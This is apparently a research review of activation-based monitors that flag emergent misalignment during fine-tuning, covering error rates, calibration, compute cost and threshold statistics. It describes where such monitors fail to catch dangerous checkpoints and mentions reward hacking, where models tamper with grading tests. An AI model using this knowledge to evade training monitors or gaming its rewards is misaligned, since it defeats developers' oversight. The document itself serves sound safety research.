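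The ratio did seem to help in choosing which layers to intervene on. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for moving activations along a safety direction, which separates refusing from complying. Penalising the five peak layers of the 7B model reduced the share of fulfilled requests to 11.3%. When they added four deeper layers, three of them with ratios below 1, the share was 19.3%. In the 3B model, penalising the seven peak layers was not enough and left the share at 18.7%, but penalising 14 layers with ratios above 1 brought it back to 10.0%. However, each figure comes from a single training run. Changing only the strength of the penalty moved the 3B result between 7.7% and 18.0% with no clear pattern, so a gap of eight points between two sets of layers could be chance.

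Zhu and colleagues describe where two finished models changed, but do not test the ratio as a detector. They could have done so with their five other fine-tuning runs, on other data or other models, which did not meet their definition of the effect. In four of those runs, the share of fulfilled harmful requests fell. The ratio's false positive rate depends on whether it peaks similarly in those runs, but the team reports the ratio only for the two models that became less safe.

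Movement along the safety direction correlated more strongly with behaviour. In each model, the harmfulness score changed for roughly 100 prompts, and those that moved further from refusal tended to get more harmful answers (rank correlations of 0.475 and 0.277). In the 3B model, the movement had opposite signs in different layers and nearly cancelled when averaged, so a monitor that averages over layers could miss it.

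### Ten components in a vision-language model

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, a vision-language model from Google, on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with racist replies. The model then gave harmful answers about unrelated pictures. Based on the worst of three answers to each question, its misalignment score from a judge model rose from 1.4 out of 100 before training to 70.7 after.

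They then decomposed the fine-tuned model's activations at the last token and found that ten principal components held 60% to 70% of the variance. They conclude that misalignment occupies a low-dimensional subspace, and suggest monitoring that subspace during training. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion because they decomposed the misaligned model's activations rather than the difference between those activations and the original model's. Language models' activations often have a few dominant components anyway, so ten components might hold as much of the variance in the original model, or in one fine-tuned on harmless captions.

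The difference between the two models' activations is more informative. Gulati and Raval averaged this difference over prompts and subtracted a multiple of it from the model's activations as it generated answers, which lowered the misalignment score to 50.4 at best. The average shift therefore accounts for part of the harmful behaviour, and centred CKA removes it.

The behavioural results also matter for the choice of monitoring prompts. With an adapter of rank 8, the fine-tuned model scored 39.1 on questions about images but 1.2 on text questions. A developer who tested this model with text alone would have labelled it safe, and that error would have carried over to any monitor calibrated on the label.

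### Overlap between training and test prompts

Emergent misalignment affects some questions much more than others. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model's activations before fine-tuning can show which questions will be affected. They used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, trained on risky financial advice or insecure code.

They first measured how fine-tuning changed the activations for the training prompts, then found the principal components of those changes. With 128 of these components, they could reconstruct the changes for unrelated test questions with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last token. So training on financial questions had moved the activations for other questions in similar directions.

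The researchers then measured how much of each test question's activation vector, taken from the model before fine-tuning, lay within the main directions of the training prompts' activations. The activations of questions with more overlap later shifted in ways that were easier to reconstruct. At layer 32, a curve fitted to the overlap explained 84% of the variation between questions on average, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At layer 64, the last layer, it explained 26%.

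Random directions are a weak baseline, because the main directions of almost any set of prompts capture more of a question's activations than random ones do. Main directions from an unrelated set of prompts would be a fairer comparison. The experiment also included no harmless fine-tunes. Fine-tuning on harmless financial advice might well shift the same questions in the same way, so high overlap shows which questions training will affect but not whether the effect is harmful.

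A separate model predicted each test question's alignment score after fine-tuning from the question's activations before fine-tuning, using their squared projections onto 150 random directions. It explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores on questions held out from the fit. In the abstract of a workshop version, Zhang and colleagues say that the overlap itself could explain the later alignment scores, but the full paper relates the overlap only to the shifts in activations.

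Both results are true predictions, since they use only the model from before training. They predict differences between questions, given that the training data are harmful. They could help a developer choose which questions to ask at each checkpoint, but they don't distinguish a dangerous run from a safe one.

### How the trait-space monitor works

Nghiem and colleagues tested detection with a monitor that tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

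1. For each trait, write five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and combine each with 30 questions.
2. Run all 300 combinations through the starting model and record one layer's activations at the last input token. The trait's direction d is the average over the 150 expressing prompts minus the average over the 150 contradicting ones, scaled to length 1.
3. At each checkpoint, run the 115 monitoring prompts and average their activations. The drift along the trait is (h − h₀) · d / ‖h₀‖, where h is the checkpoint's average and h₀ is the starting model's.
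4. Give the seven drift values to a regressor, a model fitted beforehand to predict the share of misaligned answers. If it predicts more than 6%, raise the alarm.

To choose the layer, the team added the trait directions to the activations at several layers and looked for one where this strongly changed the model's answers without making them incoherent.

The regressor has to be fitted on training runs with known behaviour. For each of four models (LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B), the team fitted it on 12 runs covering insecure code, bad medical advice, school maths, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests. They then tested it on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. This gave 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

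### Error rates

The table compares the seven directions with other inputs to the same kind of regressor. Ridge regression predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs and penalizes large weights. A random forest averages many decision trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

| Input | Regressor | False negative rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
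| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait directions | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Seven trait directions | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Persona vector | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven data-driven principal components | Ridge | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Drift size | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
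| Adapter norm, layer by layer | Ridge | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Adapter norm, overall | Random forest | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

A random forest using the seven directions missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. The 95% intervals, which allow for the small number of runs, are 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and 0.4% to 4.4% for false alarms. All 36 final checkpoints kept their labels when a different judge model graded the same answers.

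The persona vector is the alternative most similar in method. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions in a model's activations that represent character traits. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the "evil" vector by having each model write evil and helpful answers and taking the difference between the average activations for each. It missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. With a random forest, the false alarm rate fell to 8.4%, but the miss rate rose to 14.7%.

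The meaning of the directions matters. Seven directions for traits such as humour, formality and warmth missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints with a random forest, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. But the regressor matters as much. With ridge regression, the trait directions did worse overall than the principal components, which came from the drift in the calibration runs and had no meaning chosen in advance. With a random forest the principal components missed 58.5%. So the low error rates belong to one combination of directions and regressor, and the calibration data gave no strong reason to prefer the random forest to gradient boosting. (For most of the rival inputs, the table shows the regressor that missed fewest dangerous checkpoints in the test itself, which is a small advantage for them.)

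The monitor may also need fewer than seven directions. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together gave the same decisions as all seven, and honesty alone missed only 2.8%. But another set of three chosen on the calibration data (harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking) missed every dangerous LLaMA checkpoint. The traits that mattered most were almost completely different from model to model.

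The monitor also depends on calibration data from misaligned runs of the same model. When the team left the medical data out of the calibration and tested on it, the random forest missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in LLaMA and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. A random forest averages the rates in its calibration data, so it cannot predict a rate above the highest of them. The remaining calibration data contained three dangerous checkpoints for LLaMA and none for Qwen or Gemma.

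The test data may not have been very new to a monitor calibrated on bad advice, since two of the three test datasets consist of bad advice and one includes medical advice. To check, the team removed all the bad-advice datasets from the calibration and added number sequences and the reckless accounts of extreme sports. The monitor then missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs and flagged 5.3% of the safe ones. Without the extreme sports accounts, it missed 68.0% of the dangerous checkpoints. The monitor can therefore recognise a kind of harmful data it has not seen, as long as the calibration includes other data that made the model misbehave.

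### Matched benign controls

The test behind the 2.0% false positive rate was easier than it appears. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 156 came from the number-sequence runs, which failed to make any model misaligned and hardly moved the activations. The other 95 came from runs that became dangerous, and all five false alarms occurred among them, a rate of 5.3%. No run in the main test combined harmless training with a large drift.

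The extreme-sports experiment fills this gap. For every prompt with a reckless reply, the team had GPT-4o write a sensible one, then trained each model three times on each set of replies, with the same prompts and settings. The table gives averages over the final checkpoints. The drift column is calculated from the published drift sizes for Mistral and Gemma.

| Model | Misaligned answers, reckless / sensible | Drift of sensible runs, relative to reckless | Predicted rate, reckless / sensible |
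|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% / 0% | about 36% | 14.7% / 4.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 22.2% / 0% | 72% | 16.3% / 3.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% / 0.5% | 65% | 6.4% / 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% / 0% | about 31% | 16.3% / 0.6% |

Across the 312 checkpoints of these runs, the random forest missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones (6.2%) and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones as dangerous (0.9%). The six misses had true rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, close to the threshold. Four of them were in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints.

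This is the best evidence that a monitor can respond to harmful content and not just to training in general. The reckless runs also drifted further in every model, so a well-placed threshold for each model could have separated the final checkpoints by drift size alone. That threshold would be hard to set in advance from other data, and the published results for this control cover only the seven directions.

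The control also covers only one subject and one style of reply. GPT-4o wrote the sensible accounts, while the reckless ones came from an existing dataset, so the two may differ in length or manner as well as in safety. Rao and colleagues found a length effect in financial advice, so this is worth checking. Control runs also need behavioural tests, because training on harmless data does not guarantee a safe label. Nine Mistral checkpoints from the school-maths runs were above the 6% threshold.

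### Whether the alarm came early

Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous. The alarm first fired at the same checkpoint as the visible misbehaviour in 16 of them, earlier in four and later in four. On average it fired 0.4 training steps early, ranging from 10 steps late to 20 steps early.

The published error counts imply that all four early alarms came from runs on risky financial advice, three with LLaMA and one with Qwen. Three of the late alarms came from Gemma runs on wrong professional advice, and the fourth from a Qwen run on risky financial advice. These eight runs account for every error in the main test. The monitor missed one dangerous checkpoint in each run with a late alarm, and the runs with early alarms produced all five false positives. The monitor still eventually flagged all 24 dangerous runs and none of the 12 safe ones.

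A lead or delay of one checkpoint may mean little, because a single bad answer can change a checkpoint's label and shift the apparent start of misbehaviour by 10 steps.

These results give little support to the hope that activations reveal misalignment well before behaviour does. But the regressor was trained only to estimate the current rate of misaligned answers, and a good estimate crosses 6% when the true rate does. The current monitor is therefore a substitute for frequent behavioural tests. A regressor trained to predict the rate 20 or 30 steps later might give more warning. This is worth trying because the toxic-character feature of Wang and colleagues became more active while their behavioural score was still zero.

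### Where the monitor stopped working

Several changes of setting left the ranking of checkpoints mostly intact but made the threshold unreliable. The table shows the random forest's errors under the usual definition of danger, above 6%, but the last row holds at every threshold tried.

| Change | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Reworded system prompts for the traits | 8.8% | 2.0% |
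| Training all weights instead of LoRA adapters | 21.7% | 0% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 14B, calibrated on the smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 14B, calibrated on the smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 14B, calibrated on its own runs | 16.4% | 0% |
| Starting model already misaligned | 100% | 0% |

Under full fine-tuning, drift levelled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, and the regressor underestimated the danger. The AUROC was still 0.931. Lowering the alarm threshold to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but the team chose that value by looking at the test labels. Full fine-tuning also made LLaMA misaligned on the number sequences that had been harmless under LoRA, and 23 of the 83 missed checkpoints came from those runs.

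The random forest missed all 55 dangerous Qwen 14B checkpoints, even though the calibration included the 7B version of the same model. Ridge regression missed 34.5% of them.

A more basic problem arises when the starting model is already misaligned. The monitor measures drift from that model, so it reads zero at the first step however badly the model behaves. Recalibrating on misaligned starting models helped only partly. The team got the best balance by raising both the cutoff for counting a checkpoint as dangerous and the alarm threshold to 22%. The monitor then missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the others. A developer should test the starting model's behaviour before relying on comparisons with it.

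Long harmless runs caused false alarms. The team fine-tuned the models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and every checkpoint stayed below the 6% line. An alarm that used only the distance moved along the main axis of drift flagged about 69% of these checkpoints. Adding the step number and the average speed of movement, and including a long harmless run in the calibration, reduced false alarms to zero in three models and 2.8% in Gemma. The revised alarm also caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice. A similar classifier that used all seven directions and the step number flagged 95% of the harmless LLaMA checkpoints, although the extra directions had helped in short runs.

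### What follows for CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance

Nghiem and colleagues did not test CCA, CKA or Procrustes distance, and the other three studies give no error rates for them. Drift size is also a single number for how far the model has moved, but it measures only the average shift across prompts. The centred scores remove that shift and measure the differences between prompts. The 24.0% miss rate for drift size therefore doesn't show whether CKA's would be higher or lower.

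Drift size measures how far a model has moved but not in which direction. Of the 52 checkpoints it missed, 27 came from LLaMA trained on wrong professional advice. This is probably because LLaMA's insecure-code runs in the calibration data had moved about as far while staying below 6%, so the regressor had learned to treat that much drift as safe. CKA with the starting model has the same limitation. If a harmless run and a harmful one lower it equally, no threshold can separate them. Long harmless training probably lowers CKA too, in which case a fixed threshold would produce false alarms like those on Alpaca.

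Subspace overlap would be at a disadvantage against the seven principal components, which missed 18.0%. The regressor was given how far each checkpoint had moved along each component and in which direction. The overlap between the drift and those components would discard both.

The scores could add useful information. In the 3B model of Zhu and colleagues, CKA at layer 23 fell to 0.82 on harmful prompts and 0.92 on harmless ones, so the relations between prompts had changed, more so for harmful prompts. Using many layers may also help. The overall adapter norm missed 50.2% of dangerous checkpoints, while the layer-by-layer norms missed 17.1%. A regressor could take debiased CKA at every layer, computed separately on harmful and harmless prompts, which would keep both distances and avoid the unstable ratio.

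A fair test would add these values, and uncentred Procrustes distance, to the comparison above, using the same runs and regressors. Errors on the extreme-sports controls and the long Alpaca runs should be listed separately, since those are the harmless runs in which activations moved a lot. The test should also compare a regressor given both the scores and the seven directions with one given the directions alone, because a score that is a poor monitor by itself can still correct some of another monitor's errors.

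### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

All of these detection results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model scores well without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that grade its code. Nghiem et al. and Gulati and Raval both cite MacDiarmid, Wright et al. (2025), who found that models that learned to hack rewards also became misaligned in other ways.

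Activations may be informative here too. Nghiem and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao that detected reward hacking from activations while the model was generating an answer. Judging a checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts is a different task, and it is not known whether the seven directions work in reinforcement learning. They may not, since the training method alone was enough to make the threshold fail under full fine-tuning, and Nabi found that a direction for reasoning changed a good deal during reinforcement learning.

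One could create a matched control in this setting by training two copies of a model on the same coding tasks, with a loophole in the grading for only one copy. Both would drift as they learned to write code, but only the copy with the loophole could learn to cheat. The labels would need to include how often each checkpoint exploits the loophole, because a model might cheat on tests long before it gives a bad answer to any of the usual 72 questions.

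## Computing cost and alarm thresholds

Computing the similarity scores mostly takes little computation. Running the prompts through the model, decomposing big weight matrices, and training enough harmless runs to know what score is normal all take more. The estimates below are for a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer, with 1,000 monitoring prompts of 200 tokens each.

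### The cost of one checkpoint

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The 200,000 tokens therefore take

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 200,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations,

or about 11 seconds on a processor that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Linear CKA adds almost no computation to the forward pass. The prompt-by-prompt table XXᵀ has a million entries, each the sum of 4,096 products. Since the table is symmetric, only half of it needs computing, which takes about 4 × 10⁹ operations. The tables for all 32 layers take 1.3 × 10¹¹, or 0.004% of the forward pass, and the reference's tables need computing only once. Procrustes distance uses the singular values of XᵀY, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Because X and Y have only 1,000 rows each, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with the same nonzero singular values can be decomposed instead. The number of operations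 in a decomposition grows with the cube of the matrix's size, so the smaller matrix takes about one-seventieth as many.

At two bytes per number, storing activations from all 32 layers and the input embedding takes 0.27 GB per checkpoint for the last token of every prompt, or 54 GB for every token. Over 60 checkpoints, the totals are 16 GB and 3.2 TB, so developers who want averages over tokens should compute them while the model runs and store only the averages.

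In a short run, the forward pass can take more compute than the training it monitors. Nghiem and colleagues used about 16 examples per step, or 160 between checkpoints. If those examples also had 200 tokens each, ten steps of LoRA training on the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 10¹⁵ operations, a third of the number needed for the 1,000 prompts. Such runs need fewer prompts or less frequent checks. With tens of thousands of examples between checkpoints, monitoring adds little to the total compute.

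### Comparison with behavioural testing

Nghiem and colleagues compare computing requirements by number of tokens. The table does the same for the 8-billion-parameter model. It assumes answers of 600 tokens (their maximum) and two judge calls per answer, and it excludes the tokens in the questions. The last row is for Zhang and colleagues' large question set.

| Check at one checkpoint | Tokens | Operations | Judge calls |
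|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 115 prompts of 200 tokens | 23,000 | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0 |
| 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens | 200,000 | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 0 |
| 72 questions, one answer each | 43,200 | 6.9 × 10¹⁴ | 144 |
| 1,414 questions, 50 answers each | 42 million | 6.8 × 10¹⁷ | 141,400 |

Running the monitor on 1,000 long prompts takes more than four times as many operations as the 72-question test. The monitor still has practical advantages, because the test generates answers one token at a time, which uses a processor inefficiently, and its judge calls add expense. With 115 prompts of 30 tokens, the monitor would take only about a twelfth of the test's operations. But the saving is large only when compared with a test precise enough to be conclusive, such as the 1,414-question test, which takes about 200 times as many operations as the 1,000 prompts.

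### Decomposing weight matrices

Scores based on weights don't need a forward pass, but they can be much slower to compute. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured principal angles between a model's weight matrices before and after fine-tuning, keeping all the singular vectors. The computing time grows with the cube of the matrix's smaller dimension. GaLore, a training method, repeatedly decomposes gradient matrices, which have the same shapes as the weight matrices. *Q-GaLore* (2024) reports that decomposing them all once takes about 10 minutes for LLaMA 7B on one RTX A6000 graphics processor, and *GaLore 2* (2025) reports up to 20 minutes for a model of the same size. At those speeds, 60 checkpoints would take 10 to 20 hours.

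A monitor rarely needs all the singular vectors. For a square matrix, keeping them all would make the overlap 1, because both subspaces would be the whole space. Randomised decomposition finds only the top k directions. It multiplies the matrix by a thin random matrix with slightly more than k columns, which gives random mixtures dominated by the largest directions, and then decomposes a much smaller matrix built from the result. *GaLore+* (2024) reports that for an m by n matrix this takes on the order of mn × log(k) operations, compared with mn × min(m, n) for a full decomposition.

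*GaLore 2* found the randomised method 15 times faster than the exact one, with no loss in the trained model's accuracy. *GlowQ* (2026), a paper on model compression, reports that the randomised method took 5.2 seconds on LLaMA 3.2 3B, compared with 42.9 for the exact one. The compressed model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 8.21 with the plain randomised method and 8.16 with the exact one. One power iteration, an extra multiplication by the matrix and its transpose, eliminated this difference and added almost no time.

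These results show that the approximate directions are good enough for training or compression, but not that they are good enough for a monitor. A model may perform equally well with a slightly wrong subspace, while the overlap score depends on the subspace itself. *Randomized subspace iteration* (2018) gives bounds on the angles between the true and the computed subspace. The angles are zero if the matrix has exactly rank k. Otherwise, the bounds depend on the ratio of the largest dropped singular value to the kept ones. Each power iteration multiplies the error by roughly the square of that ratio. If the last kept value is 10 and the next is 5, two iterations reduce the error from that direction to about 3% (0.5⁵). If the next value is 9, they reduce it only to 59% (0.9⁵). Setting the rank just before a large drop in the singular values therefore makes the approximation more accurate as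 well as the score more stable.

The error can also be estimated without an exact decomposition. *Efficient Bounds and Estimates for Canonical Angles in Randomized Subspace Approximations* (Dong, Martinsson and Nakatsukasa, 2022) gives estimates of the angles between the approximate and exact subspaces, which can be computed before or after running the randomized decomposition. A simpler check is to decompose the same matrix twice with different random numbers. If the two results overlap by 0.97, a fall of 0.03 between checkpoints is not evidence that the subspace changed. *GaLore 2* warns that the signs of singular vectors are arbitrary and can flip between two nearly identical matrices. These flips change the cosine between individual singular vectors but not the subspace overlap.

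For LoRA there is an exact shortcut. One first factors each of the thin matrices into perpendicular columns and a small square matrix, B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A. Then

BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ,

and only the r by r matrix in brackets needs decomposing. *W2T* (2026) proves that this gives the same singular values and vectors as decomposing the full update, apart from rounding. *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA* (2026) gives the cost as the order of d₁r² + d₂r² + r³ for a d₁ by d₂ update. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, that is about 33,000 times less than 4,096³. Memory falls too, from several gibibytes per adapter to a few tens of mebibytes in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026). There is no reason to use a randomised method on a LoRA update.

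### Many comparisons and many rows

Comparing every layer at every checkpoint with every other is sometimes useful for studying a run afterwards. A run with 32 layers and 60 checkpoints produces 1,920 activation matrices, or about 1.8 million pairs. CKA is practical at this scale because it needs only one table per matrix, and comparing two tables takes about two million operations. Procrustes distance needs a new decomposition for every pair. At a tenth of a second each, the decompositions would take 51 hours. An alarm only needs to compare each layer at each checkpoint with that layer's reference, and those 1,920 comparisons would take about three minutes.

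CKA takes a lot of memory when there are many rows. If every token is a row, the table of pairwise similarities for 200,000 tokens has 4 × 10¹⁰ entries and takes 160 GB at four bytes each. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, avoid this with minibatch CKA. They split the inputs into batches of 256, compute the debiased quantities H(K, L), H(K, K) and H(L, L) in each batch, and average each quantity over all batches before forming the ratio. They prove that the average of H over random splits converges to its value for the full dataset. In their experiments, they used ten passes over the test images.

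Comparing prompts only within batches mainly saves memory. One pass over 1,000 prompts in batches of 250 computes a quarter of the entries in the full table, so ten passes take two and a half times as many operations as computing the full table. There is no point in using the method for 1,000 prompts. It also adds random error when the number of passes is limited, because each pass leaves out pairs of prompts in different batches. Using the same splits at every checkpoint makes the scores easier to compare.

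*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) describes a cruder alternative, computing a score on one small random batch. This can also be applied to SVCCA and PWCCA, but a small batch makes their bias worse.

### Calibration runs

Setting up the monitor takes more computation than running it. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues trained 12 calibration runs and tested all 156 checkpoints, which required 11,232 answers and 22,464 judge calls. They treat this as one-time work spread over later runs. The monitor can save at most 13 tests in a later run with 13 checkpoints, so it takes at least 12 such runs to save as many tests as the setup used, without counting the computation for training the calibration runs. If half the later checkpoints set off the alarm and need testing anyway, it takes 24 runs.

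An alarm based on distance from harmless training needs no harmful runs to set its threshold, but it needs many more harmless ones.

### Setting the threshold

The procedure below is a synthesis of the statistical results and the experiments on misaligned runs.

1. Train benign runs of the same kind as the run to be monitored, with the same starting model, training method, learning rate, length and type of task. Test them behaviourally.
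2. Record the score at every planned checkpoint and find its spread across runs separately at each training step, since harmless runs drift too.
3. Set the threshold from this spread and freeze it.
4. Apply it to harmful runs and their matched benign controls, using datasets that played no part in steps 1 to 3. Report misses and false alarms per run as well as per checkpoint.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, provide the statistics for step 3. If n benign runs are available, the p-value of a new score is

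p = (1 + the number of benign scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1).

If a new run's p-value comes from ranking its score against the scores of n benign runs, a harmless run has at most a 1% chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, as long as the new run is of the same kind as the benign ones. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% false alarm rate requires at least 99 benign runs. With 12 runs, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.077. Sixty checkpoints from one run don't count as 60 runs, because they share the same data and random seed.

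The 1% false-alarm rate is also only an average over developers who each collect their own benign runs. For one developer with 99 runs, the formula of Bates and colleagues gives a 14% chance that the true rate is above 2% and a 5% chance that it is above 3%. A developer who sets the threshold at the most extreme benign score needs 230 runs to be 90% sure that the rate is below 1%.

Few developers will do that many training runs. They can instead assume that the scores at each step follow a normal distribution. With 12 runs, a 1% limit then lies 2.83 standard deviations from the mean. Training 12 runs is feasible, but the normality assumption matters most in the tail, where 12 runs provide almost no evidence.

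Some of the "benign" runs used to set the threshold may be misaligned. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that such contamination usually makes false alarms rarer and misses more common, because the bad examples tend to have extreme scores and push the threshold outwards. If the threshold is the most extreme of 99 scores, one misaligned run is enough to cause this. Contamination is a real risk, since some of the school-maths checkpoints in the trait-space study were above the danger line.

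Step 4 needs new datasets because new random seeds are too easy a test. The random forest's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of dangerous and safe checkpoints it classified correctly) was 94.7% when Nghiem and colleagues held out one seed at a time from their calibration runs, but 71.7% when they held out one dataset at a time.

The 6% threshold was chosen using the held-out seeds. At 5%, the monitor missed 16.0% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 1.4% of safe ones. At 6%, it missed 8.4% and wrongly flagged 2.2%. The same number defines both a dangerous checkpoint and an alarm, so these rates don't show an ordinary trade-off between misses and false alarms. It is clearer to decide first what rate of bad answers is unacceptable and then adjust the alarm separately.

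The range of workable thresholds can be narrow. The alarm for long runs outputs a probability of danger and fires at 0.5. On the test runs, lowering this threshold to 0.4 raised the false alarm rate for Qwen from 0% to 25%, and raising it to 0.6 made the alarm miss 26.4% of dangerous LLaMA checkpoints.

### Repeated testing

A 1% false alarm rate per score is far too high for a monitor that scores every layer at every checkpoint. With 32 layers and 60 checkpoints there are 1,920 scores, so a harmless run produces about 19 false alarms on average. The scores are correlated, so the alarms will tend to cluster in some runs, but that doesn't change the average.

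Dividing the 1% by 1,920 would solve the problem in theory. With the p-values above, however, it would require 191,999 benign runs.

A better solution is to reduce each run to a single number, its most extreme standardised score across all layers and steps. One set of benign runs provides the mean and standard deviation for standardising the scores at each layer and step, and a second benign set provides the alarm threshold. With 99 runs in the second set, an alarm that fires at any checkpoint where a new run's score exceeds all 99 values has a false alarm rate of 1% for the whole run. Including every layer lowers sensitivity, because 31 irrelevant layers raise the threshold for the one that matters, so it helps to choose a few layers in advance.

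Pooling many weak signals is riskier. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent, but p-values calculated from the same benign runs are not. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many tests as calibration points, a nominal 5% error rate becomes 20.5%. They also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, still works for separate test cases. It would suit screening many finished runs with one p-value each, but not monitoring successive checkpoints of a single run.

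### Base rates

Even with a low false alarm rate, most alarms can be false. The next table applies the trait-space monitor's error rates, 1.8% misses and 2.0% false alarms, to 10,000 checkpoints.

| Share of checkpoints that are dangerous | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (as in the test) | 4,517 | 108 | 98% |
| 10% | 982 | 180 | 85% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 33% |
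| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that detect computer intrusions and concluded that the false alarm rate limits their usefulness. Under Axelsson's assumptions, that rate had to be about 1 in 100,000. A training monitor makes far fewer decisions, so it can tolerate a higher rate. If 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, a false alarm rate of 0.11% would make 90% of alarms correct.

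The 33% figure is uncertain. It falls from 71% to 18% as the false alarm rate rises from 0.4% to 4.4%, the limits of the published 95% interval. The false alarm rate may also differ when most runs are harmless. None of the 12 safe runs in the main test triggered an alarm, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 22% per run.

### What an alarm should trigger

If two alarms in three are false, stopping the run at every alarm would be wasteful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in computer security, where acting on every signal takes a lot of resources and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Waiting for a second alarm is also reasonable during training, because nobody is using the model yet and the developers can return to a saved checkpoint. In the trait-space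 setting, this would delay the response by 10 steps.

The better response to an alarm is a larger behavioural test than usual. With 72 answers and a limit of four bad ones, a checkpoint that gives 10% bad answers would pass about one time in seven. In the 1% row of the table, the alarm fires at only 3% of checkpoints. With the compute needed for a 72-answer test at every checkpoint, developers could instead collect about 2,400 answers at each alarm, which would reduce the standard error at a 6% bad-answer rate from 2.8 percentage points to 0.5. The questions should include variants of the prompts that moved most. While the test runs, developers can keep the flagged checkpoint and the one before it, and read the training examples used between them. They should stop or roll back the run if the test confirms the problem, and keep the result as calibration data either way.

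### When to recalibrate

The trait-space thresholds failed after changes to the model, the training method and the starting state, so each of these changes requires new calibration runs. Calibrating for a longer training run requires benign runs of the same length. Changing the chat format, the numerical precision or the monitoring prompts directly alters the activations, which requires at least recomputing the reference.

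A few new benign runs can show whether an old threshold still holds. Suppose a developer trains five and compares their scores with a threshold that a tenth of benign runs should exceed. If the calibration is still valid, three or more of the five will exceed it less than 1% of the time. This check detects only an excess of false alarms. A monitor that has stopped responding to anything would pass, so the developer should include a harmful run as well.

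### Why silence is not clearance

If 1% of checkpoints are dangerous and the monitor misses 1.8% of those, only about 2 in 10,000 checkpoints without an alarm are dangerous. But the miss rate reached 100% in some transfer tests, where the absence of an alarm carries no information. Even catching all 24 dangerous runs in the main test is compatible with a long-run miss rate of 12%.

A monitor can also miss misbehaviour if its prompts leave out the inputs that trigger it. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models behave differently on some inputs, their activations on those inputs must differ at some layer, unless the difference arises only in the final one. Nghiem and colleagues likewise say their results do not cover deliberately hidden backdoors or models that recognise when they are being evaluated.

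Developers should test the final checkpoint's behaviour whether or not an alarm has fired, and also test a random sample of earlier checkpoints that raised no alarm. Random testing is a slow way to discover a broken monitor, however. If 1% of checkpoints are dangerous and the monitor misses all of them, developers must test about 300 checkpoints that raised no alarm to have a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous one. They can discover the same failure much sooner by occasionally doing a small, deliberately harmful training run.
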